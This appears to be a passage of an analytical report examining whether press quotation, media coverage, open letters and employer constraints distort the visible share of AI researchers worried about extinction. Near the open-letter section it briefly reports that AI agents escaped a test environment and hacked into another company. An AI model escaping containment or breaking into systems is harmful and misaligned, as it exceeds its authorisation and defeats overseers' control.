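The Forecasting Research Institute tried much longer exposure in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) made forecasts and debated them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by then, so they disagreed about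 its effects. Their extinction estimates converged very little despite extensive discussion.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 22 forecasters and AI experts, some concerned and some sceptical, looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. When concerned participants were paired with sceptical ones, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The most useful question, whether an evaluator would find before 2030 that an AI model had highly dangerous abilities, narrowed that gap by only 1.2 points.

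*Why They Disagree* (2025) offers a reason for this stubbornness. It analyses the arguments of prominent optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast and finds that they differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about how intelligence and control work, and much less in their moral views. Field found a similar division between respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who sees AI as a tool can read a lot about agents that resist being switched off and conclude that it doesn't apply to AI.

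The participants in both of the institute's projects had made forecasts before the debates began, and many had held their opinions for years. That they changed their minds so little is therefore weak evidence about how a researcher who has never considered the subject would respond. Surveys of such researchers don't suggest that the arguments have a large effect either. Between 2016 and 2023, arguments about extinction from AI spread from specialist forums to the front pages, but the AI Impacts median, though it has weaknesses as evidence, stayed steady and shows no obvious rise in worry.

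Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference between the medians of 5% and 9% in 2023, it would move a typical researcher only a fifth of the way from 5% to the summit's 25%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who chooses to specialise. The main reason to doubt this is that years of full-time work may change people in ways that a short passage or a two-month project can't. Researchers can also become worried late in their careers. Hinton and Bengio had studied AI for decades before they began to warn the public, so their worry didn't come from the subject being new to them.

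Following the same people for years would give better evidence. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project, tracks the forecasts of computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). It could show whether individual experts become more worried over time. But its experts were already established when they joined, so it can't show whether they were worried before they began to study AI. To find that out, researchers would have to survey students before they choose a specialism and again several years later, including those who have left the field.

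## Whom journalists quote

Critics of AI news coverage often complain both that journalists keep quoting the same few senior researchers and that they prefer researchers with something frightening to say. The first could be true without the second, because those few researchers might be calmer than their colleagues. There is strong evidence that reporters rely on a few people, but the evidence that they favour alarming ones is patchy, and some of it suggests the opposite.

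### A few names

The most detailed count comes from *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study by Scott Brennen and three colleagues for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. They listed the 150 most cited academics in Britain, and the 150 most cited in the United States, who described themselves on Google Scholar as specialists in AI or related methods. They then counted how often each name appeared with AI-related keywords in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019.

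| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all mentions that went to the ten most mentioned academics | 76.9% | 70% |
| Those ten academics' share of citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Academics with no mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |
| Share of mentions that went to the ten most cited academics | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Share of mentions that went to academics with industry ties | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Those academics' share of citations | 15% | 19.3% |

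The academics whom the press never mentioned accounted for more than half of the citations in each country, so not all of them were minor figures. Brennen's team found no statistically significant relationship between citations and mentions. The strongest predictor of mentions was a tie to industry, such as a job at a technology company alongside a university post. On average, academics with such ties received about 35 times as many mentions as other academics in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, although the team warns that these estimates are very uncertain.

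The British top ten averaged 7.7% of mentions each, while the other 140 academics averaged less than 0.2%. If one of the ten became worried about extinction, the share of concerned researchers among the 150 would rise by less than one percentage point, but their share of mentions would rise by nearly eight points.

Relying on so few people can therefore distort the picture even if reporters don't choose them for their views. Suppose journalists pick ten researchers at random from a field in which 10% are concerned, and then quote only those ten for years. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is concerned, and a 7% chance that at least three are. Readers would think that nobody in the field was concerned in the first case, and that 30% or more were in the second.

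The Reuters Institute team counted names, so an article about a company hiring a professor counted as much as a long interview. The team left out researchers without a university address, and its sample ended three years before ChatGPT.

### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen's team also interviewed British technology journalists, who gave mostly practical explanations. A reporter on a deadline needs a usable quotation quickly, and a new source takes time to find and may not provide one. One journalist said that reporters who find someone with a plausible manner "kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which encouraged them to return to topics that had already attracted readers.

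Press offices make some sources easier to reach than others. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they regularly did. Many university press offices can't match the efforts of large technology companies, which may explain part of the advantage of industry ties. Being well known could also lead to industry ties, because companies recruit academics who are already prominent. One British journalist complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had "bought up everybody".

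Some journalists also admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets or from press releases. A tabloid reporter described this as "bridging the line with stealing". If a researcher gives one interview and four other websites rework it, the next reporter who searches for an AI expert will find five articles quoting that researcher.

Some of these habits could produce a preference for alarm, though none requires one. Matthew Hutson, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes in her Freethink article, argues that people are naturally drawn to threatening news. A reporter with a traffic target has a reason to open with the more frightening of two quotations. Press releases probably have the opposite effect, since companies mostly write them to promote products. Famous researchers may also feel freer to speak than junior ones, which would further concentrate quotations among them, whatever their opinions.

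Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated also have reasons to talk to journalists. Among the academics whom the Reuters Institute team interviewed, Kate Devlin of King's College London wanted to correct misconceptions about AI, and David Hogg of the University of Leeds wanted people to understand its limitations. Supporters of the inflation account argue that unconcerned people rarely bother to speak up. Two people can't show how common these motives are, but they show that worry isn't the only reason to accept an interview.

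### The same people with a different message

Canadian newspapers relied heavily on a few computer scientists before those scientists became famous for their warnings. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) describe their team's study of coverage from 2012 to 2021. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk, appeared more often. The newspapers also favoured Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist Joëlle Pineau and entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné.

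Dandurand and colleagues describe these people as advocates for AI with a professional interest in its success. Newspapers mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking more than any other critic, but his 71 mentions were only about a seventh of Bengio's total. One journalist explained the preference for computer scientists by asking who could be better to talk about AI "other than the one who is actually making it".

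Anyone who treated this coverage as a fair sample of AI researchers would have concluded that the field's leaders were enthusiasts. Then Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. Nicole Janssen, an AI entrepreneur, has since complained to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that "a lot of their narrative is very negative on AI". Reporters could keep calling the same two people and get a different message. This is the best evidence that press attention amplifies whatever a few prominent researchers believe.

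The Canadian case also shows that a newspaper can quote a concerned researcher without showing the concern. Suppose a newspaper quotes 100 researchers in a year, and 40 of them would give extinction at least a 10% chance if asked. Most of the articles are about medical scans, start-ups and research grants, so only five of the 40 mention extinction. Readers then see 5% of the quoted researchers express the concern, although 40% hold it. The share readers see depends on which stories editors commission as well as on whom reporters call.

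### Who spoke after ChatGPT

News coverage of AI grew enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that mentions of government agencies and of people in leadership positions also rose significantly. The paper infers that company leaders and governments gained influence over the discussion, but it did not check who made the statements in the articles.

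Hanna Barakat and her colleagues report that 67% of the people The New York Times quoted in its AI coverage between January and March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry (Barakat, 2024, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*). The other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. The newspaper tended to call industry insiders simply "experts", but it described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". According to Barakat, its articles usually presented people from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had argued.

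A sceptic here is someone who doubts companies' claims about their products, and who may or may not worry about extinction. Barakat doesn't report how many articles the team examined, and three months of one newspaper is a narrow sample.

German newspapers were more balanced. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, studied ten of them from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and entrepreneurs were the two largest groups of speakers, appearing almost equally often. But most of the expertise speakers offered was practical experience of developing AI, often from business. Fewer speakers contributed scientific knowledge of how the systems work or professional assessments of their effects.

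Both sets of results fit an older pattern. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets and found that 33% of sources came from industry, more than from any other group, and 17% from universities. Lüders and colleagues report that Chuan and colleagues found business sources in 65% of 399 American newspaper articles and researchers in 29%.

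Industry-led coverage can include warnings about AI, because company leaders issue them too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has compared AI with the mastery of fire, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned that its development could "go quite wrong". A researcher's employer is also a poor guide to his or her opinion, since respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Counting sources by employer therefore doesn't show which opinions they hold.

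### How much coverage is about extinction

Weiss-Blatt bases her case that the press prefers alarm partly on studies of coverage from early 2023. In Freethink, she cites a Columbia University study that found reporters described ChatGPT in extreme utopian and dystopian terms, and a British analysis that found headlines were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. She concludes that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, called the result the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI.

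Many computer scientists share this impression. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reports that they complain in private about relentlessly negative stories obsessed with "killer robots", but thinks the research mostly contradicts them. One review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI mainly as an economic subject. Most of that research predates the generative AI boom, and early work on British headlines since then has found that they alternate between great promise and imminent danger.

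Coverage just before the boom was calm. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. About 46% of them focused mainly on AI's benefits and 37% mainly on its costs. The most common criticism, which appeared in over half of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared.

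Vicsek and colleagues also found that the tone of an article depended on whom the reporter quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% of articles emphasised benefits. When nobody did, only 12% were mainly positive. Articles that quoted activists were the most critical, but there were only eight such articles. These figures show that the choice of sources matters a great deal, at least for opinions about products. They can't show whether reporters later preferred researchers who feared extinction, because the study ended five months before ChatGPT appeared.

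The largest count that covers the AI boom is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used an OpenAI language model to list the harms in each one. They found 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, from outlets in 27 countries.

| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting negative effects |
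|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive and sexual material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles fall into the existential category, less than 3% of the 42,853 whose text the team collected. Extinction was therefore a minor theme in ordinary coverage, even during the period when TIME ran a cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY".

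The numbers are approximate. The team kept only risk categories in which the model had caught at least 70% of the examples that human coders had labelled. If it missed 30% of the articles about existential risk, the true figure would be nearer 10%, although the model will also have included some articles by mistake. The team couldn't collect most of the articles it had identified, often because of paywalls, so major subscription newspapers may be under-represented. An average over almost three years also hides any surge in spring 2023. A passing reference in the last paragraph counts as much as a cover story, though far fewer people will remember it.

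The closest UCL survey figure to the 7.2% for news is the 9% or 10% of written answers that concerned extinction, control, disempowerment or advanced AI, because the news category also covers loss of control. Articles had more opportunity to mention extinction, since they could list any number of risks, while the survey asked researchers for only one. The press therefore does not seem to have given the subject more space than researchers' answers would justify. This is some evidence against the claim that news in general exaggerates their concern, but not against the claim that a few very visible stories do.

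Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked more closely at six countries. About 20% of the American articles that reported harms raised AI system safety, failures and limitations. The concerns in this category ranged from AI wiping out humankind, in right-leaning outlets, to chatbots with poor judgment and weak safeguards, in left-leaning ones. Many of these articles were about faulty software, so readers who saw only the 20% figure could easily overestimate how often extinction came up.

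Catastrophic imagery about AI has spread well beyond the American right. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change between June 2020 and September 2023. They argue that the newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, because journalists gave too little space to people who want to resist AI altogether.

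### Who writes about long-term risk

Opinion pages show more directly which experts warn about AI's risks, because the authors sign their arguments. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles about AI published between 2000 and October 2023, and kept 74. Three researchers read the articles and judged whether the central argument of each concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical dangers, including threats to humanity's existence), a short-term risk (concrete problems such as biased facial recognition) or no risk.

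Of the 74 articles, 11 centred on long-term risk, 31 on short-term risk and 32 on no risk. Computer scientists contributed more often than academics from any other discipline, but they wrote none of the 11 articles on long-term risk. Of their 15 recorded contributions, 13 dealt with short-term risk and two with no risk. Most of the long-term articles came from people in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Without those four, the long-term share would fall from 15% to 10%.

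In Sweden, one persistent author could noticeably change how worried the country's academics appeared. Reporters had little influence on this, since opinion writers usually submit their own articles and editors choose among them. Galanos found a similar pattern for 2014 to 2018, when eminent people from outside AI research led the public warnings.

Most of the Swedish computer scientists were warning about something, and like the UCL respondents they may have chosen a nearer worry over a larger one, so we can't conclude that they thought extinction unlikely. The study is also small, and one of its authors, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 articles, one under a headline that translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Other coders classified both articles.

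### The count nobody has made

No published analysis of news coverage since 2023 appears to have recorded what the quoted researchers think about existential risk. Lüders and colleagues come closest, classifying speakers by type of expertise but deliberately leaving out what they argue. They add that the few earlier studies of sources recorded only features such as gender, country and employer. Allaham and colleagues count risks but not who raised them. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) introduces an index of "AI anxiety" for newspaper headlines, but a headline's tone doesn't show how many researchers share the anxiety.

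In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) set out to identify the main and missing voices in British news about AI as an existential threat. Horváthová closely read a selection of articles from significant moments in the debate. This method suits the study of language and power but can't measure what share of the coverage each voice gets.

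To settle the matter, a study would first need to define a researcher clearly, for example as anyone who had published at a leading AI venue in the past three years. The team would need to find every article that quoted such a person, including paywalled ones, and record whether the quotation concerned extinction or loss of control and which side it took. They would also need to count people and appearances separately and trace reused quotations to the original interview. Finally, they would need to analyze articles about extinction separately, because a reporter who needs a comment on chip prices has no reason to choose a worried researcher over an unworried one.

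The hardest part would be finding out what the quoted researchers believe. Most have never published a probability, and the sentence a reporter chose may not represent the speaker's view. The team could confidentially ask the AI Impacts question to both the quoted researchers and a random group whom the press had never quoted.

Suppose 45% of quoted researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 35% of the others. Since the press quotes only a small fraction of the field, the actual share would be close to 35%, and the response ratio r for being quoted at all would be about 1.5. If each concerned researcher who was quoted also appeared three times as often as each unconcerned one, concerned researchers would account for 71% of all appearances, twice their actual share. Repetition could also cancel the gap between 45% and 35% if the unconcerned researchers appeared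 more often.

The study would also need recent articles. The newest existing study that covers the boom uses data through October 2024, almost two years before Evan Hubinger's post about extinction drew so much attention.

### Famous sceptics

The researchers whom journalists most like to quote include some who dismiss the danger. One is LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. All three have given many interviews about AI's risks. Timnit Gebru, another prominent voice and a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, severely criticises AI companies but objects to the focus on long-term risk. An article that quotes her may be very negative about AI without adding to the visible concern about extinction.

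The effect depends on which people a reporter quotes. Two of the three winners of the 2018 award are concerned at the 10% threshold, so a reporter who quotes all three produces a visible share of 67%. Compared with the 38% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that gives an r of about 3.3. If the reporter quotes only Hinton and LeCun, the visible share is 50% and r is 1.6.

To make an article look balanced, journalists often quote one researcher who is concerned about AI risk and one who is skeptical. Half of the quoted researchers are then concerned, whether the actual share in the field is 10% or 80%, so readers cannot tell from the quotes how common the concern is. This pairing also leaves out researchers in the middle, such as those who gave the AI Impacts survey's median answer of 5%.

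Some editors have tried asking less famous people. The Conversation asked five experts *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three said no. The article still opened with Hinton, whom it credited with a 10–20% estimate of extinction within three decades. Five answers are also far too few to show what the field thinks. Even if the five had been a random sample, the actual share who would not say no could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could honestly have answered either yes or no.

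## Who signs open letters

Journalists choose whom to quote, but researchers decide for themselves whether to sign an open letter. The list of names gives a minimum number of public supporters, but not the share of readers who support the letter, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign.

Suppose the organisers of a letter email 2,000 researchers, of whom 500 sign and 300 write back to refuse. The share who agree with the text is between 25% and 85%, depending on what the other 1,200 think. If the organisers publish only the 500 names, readers can't work out that range, because the names could have come from 2,000 invitations or 20,000.

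### Four letters

| Letter | Issued by | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months | Over 50,000 within two months |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make extinction risk from AI a global priority | Hundreds |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | Over 50,000 |
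| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Develop the means to slow AI development | 1,324 by 2 August |

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its pause letter asked AI companies to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that staff wrote the text with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, and that the other signers first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication.

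The letter leaked onto social media early, and some people maliciously added others' names to it. The institute then tightened its checks. It now says on its site that it puts every published signature through email verification, spam filters and a staff review, and that it marks a signature as verified if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. By 31 March 2023 the list included more than 1,500 professors, who could be in any field. Even if all of them had been AI researchers, they would have made up less than 1% of the UCL team's arXiv list.

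The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the pause letter, but they did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which asked for no particular policy. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that who signs such a letter depends on the ideas in it. Even Yann LeCun, who dismisses existential risk, agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a broad set of guidelines for AI from 2017.

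The October 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outsmart humans, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It launched with more than 700 signatures from scientists, politicians and celebrities, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and later passed 50,000, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry signed. CBS News reported that the organisers brought in the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to President Trump's supporters. The organisers were trying to show that people of all kinds agreed, so little can be inferred about AI researchers from the total.

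The signers of the 2025 statement disagreed about what it meant. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another scientist who signed it described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter that asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories are concerned that AI systems will soon do much of the work of AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. This is close to the loss-of-control part of existential risk, but the letter gives no probability and doesn't describe the loss of control as permanent.

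### What share of AI company staff signed

Of the four letters, only the 2026 one allows a usable estimate of the share of eligible people who signed, because company staff can be counted. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, shows 1,134 signers on launch day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided that evening's slightly higher totals by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 4% across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

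LinkedIn probably overstates the number of staff. It showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, but in March the company had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). If OpenAI added the same number of people each month, it had about 6,100 employees when the letter came out. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to a securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It would have had about 4,900 in late July if it added the same number of people each month, or 4,500 if it grew by the same percentage each month.

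| Company | Signers, evening of 28 July | Share of LinkedIn headcount | Share of estimated actual headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 11–12% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | No estimate |

These estimates assume that every signer, including the anonymous ones, was a current employee of the company listed, and that everyone on the payroll could have signed. The Google figure is the weakest because Trask's denominator of 10,219 seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The share is therefore too high both for DeepMind and for Google as a whole.

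The estimates also cover all staff, not only researchers. The signers include a recruiter, a public-sector account executive and a content producer. Researchers can't be counted from job titles, because many signers gave no title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which both Anthropic and OpenAI use for engineers as well as researchers. If 80% of Anthropic's signers and half of its roughly 4,700 employees did technical work, about 19% of its technical staff signed. The 80% and the half are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on who is counted.

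The 81% of Anthropic's technical staff who didn't sign the letter may or may not have agreed with it, so the share who agreed could be anywhere from 19% to nearly 100%.

The gap between companies could reflect opinion, since people worried about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, or how comfortable employees felt signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with several co-founders, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Meta employees had conflicting examples to weigh. Their chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that on the same day their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

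Recruitment also affected who signed. Thezvi thinks the organisers focused on senior staff, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. If so, the overall 4% understates support among people who were asked personally, and the famous names make support look stronger than it was among everyone else.

### Why people sign

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned early signers of the pause letter to test whether people who sign a letter share the fears in it. They wrote to 143 people, including the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer at MIT. Thirty-seven responded, and 21 of those gave interviews.

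Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not, in one respondent's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and another signer hadn't read all of it.

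The signers wanted to draw attention to a broader complaint, that companies were developing and releasing AI too fast. Some hoped to prompt regulators to act. Others wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave them "some cover". Their concerns included misinformation, job losses, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few firms. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

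The study was a course project with a small sample, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its "unabashed sampling bias". Signers who were uncomfortable with how the public read their names had a particular reason to reply, so the study may overstate how many signers rejected the apocalyptic parts. The respondents also included law professors and company heads. Still, the study shows that people can sign a letter about catastrophe without expecting one. If only a quarter of the 1,500 professors on the list shared the letter's gravest fear, that would be 375 people, though many readers would have counted all 1,500.

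The same mixture appears in blog posts and comments from the time. O'Callahan (2023), a software engineer who supported the pause, took seriously the possibility that AI would destroy humanity but thought mass unemployment and similar problems were also sufficient reason to slow down. His name is on the 2026 list too, as a Google employee.

Of the first 1,134 signers of the 2026 letter, 70 added an optional personal comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that improve AI would set off a runaway process. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later warned publicly of extinction, also signed. Others were much less alarmed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. One of his colleagues said he was not in favour of stopping.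 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

The organisers' wording made this mixture possible. Thezvi, who supports the letter, praises it for referring to "pacing" development instead of pausing it, requesting preparation instead of action, and not spelling out the full threat. Nate Soares thought it understated the danger. A blunter letter would have had fewer signers, but each signature would have been better evidence of what the signer believed.

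Critics suggested less sincere motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the company heads who signed could simply stop developing AI. Others suspected large companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller competitors, though The Next Web notes that critics have not proved this. Neither criticism explains why hundreds of ordinary employees signed. But an executive's signature has commercial consequences that a professor's doesn't, so it is weaker evidence of private worry.

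Events also influenced who signed. A week before the 2026 letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Even Sam Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI development, said he had felt the breach "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter might have attracted fewer signatures without the breach.

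### Worried people who don't sign, and rival letters

Some of the most worried people decline to sign a letter because it is too mild. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, although *On the FLI Open Letter* records that he called it a step in the right direction and was glad others were signing. A researcher who believed six months was far too short to make powerful AI safe also had a reason not to sign, since a signature might look like agreement with the timetable. Anyone who counts non-signers as unconcerned will misclassify such people.

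Researchers with other priorities published replies within days. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the pause letter "misleading" and said it ignored "the real risks". Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their two co-authors on a paper the letter had cited objected in a joint statement that it focused on hypothetical dangers instead of the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued that people worried about the far future had helped create the problem by hyping AGI.

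The joint statement had four signers and the pause letter had more than 50,000, but this difference is weak evidence of how many researchers held each view. Gebru and her colleagues were stating their own position, while the Future of Life Institute had spent weeks recruiting signers. Comparing support for the two views would have required asking the same researchers about both texts.

When organisers do recruit AI company staff around a different concern, many sign. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter in early 2026 urging limits on military uses of AI, when the US government was pressing AI companies to relax their restrictions. Just over 500 employees of the same two companies signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day. These signature counts don't show whether Google and OpenAI staff are about equally worried about weapons and loss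 of control, because a person can sign both letters and most signed neither.

Companies have also organised open letters. In the week before Pacing the Frontier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was conspicuously absent. A company's signature reflects a decision by its management and doesn't add to the count of researchers on either side. People who support open models can also worry about extinction.

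### Anonymous and conditional signatures

Of the first 1,134 signers of Pacing the Frontier, 267 (24%) were anonymous, with only their employer's name listed. Allowing anonymity made the list up to 31% longer, depending on how many of them would not have signed publicly, and it hid the names of those who would have. The increase could have been larger in a letter that criticised employers, as the "Right to Warn" letter did.

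Almost nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign a letter that their chief executive had signed, even though they could sign anonymously. Fear of publicity therefore can't explain most of the missing names, unless employees doubted that the organisers would keep their names secret. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers used his pseudonym because they decided it was "cooler". Anonymous entries are also harder for outsiders to check, which matters because the pause letter included false names.

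A second way to protect signers is to make sure nobody has to go first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a group's behaviour can depend on how many others each member waits for before acting. In a group of 100 researchers who all agree with a letter, one might sign regardless, the next once one other person has, the next once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All of them would end up signing. But if the second researcher waited for two others instead of one, signing would stop after a single signature, even though all 100 agree with the letter.

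Organisers could prevent this by collecting pledges in confidence. Each person would state how many fellow signers they needed, and the organisers would publish the longest list that satisfied everyone on it. In both versions of the example, that list would have 100 names.

The real campaigns used a similar but less formal approach. The Future of Life Institute gathered names in private before publishing the pause letter, and Pacing the Frontier circulated among staff before its launch, so nobody had to appear alone. The 2026 list then grew by 190 names, or 17%, in five days. Some of those people may have been waiting for others to sign first, while others may have heard about it from the news. The military letter also appealed to employees' reluctance to act alone, telling them that the government's pressure worked only "if none of us know where the others stand".

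Anonymous and conditional signing would mostly add cautious people who agree with the letter, so the number of signatures, which is a minimum, would rise towards the true number of supporters. It would still be unclear how many colleagues disagree, because a letter gives them no way to register disagreement. A company's staff could find out by holding a confidential vote on the text, with options to agree, disagree or express no view, and publishing the turnout with the result. The views of those who didn't vote would remain unknown, as in surveys, but the turnout would show how many of them there were.

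## What employers let researchers say

An AI company controls its researchers' salaries, their shares and their access to the systems they might want to warn about. Under the hidden-concern account, this control keeps worried employees quiet and lowers the response ratio r below 1. This may happen because the pressure falls harder on worried employees than on sceptical ones, or because it silences everyone equally at companies where worry is more common than elsewhere.

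### How the constraints work

A confidentiality agreement covers what the company hasn't published, such as test results, unreleased models and plans. A researcher can usually still say that she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, but if her reason is an unpublished experiment, she can't give it, and she may decide that the number alone will convince nobody. A colleague who doubts the danger because the latest model did badly in private tests can't give his reason either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff may fear breaching these agreements even when they talk to outside reviewers checking the company's safety practices.

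A non-disparagement clause applies even to criticism based on public facts. Read literally, it would forbid saying "my former employer is reckless" but allow "AI may kill us all". Few people would risk their savings by relying on that distinction, especially since anyone who says the second is likely to be asked about the first.

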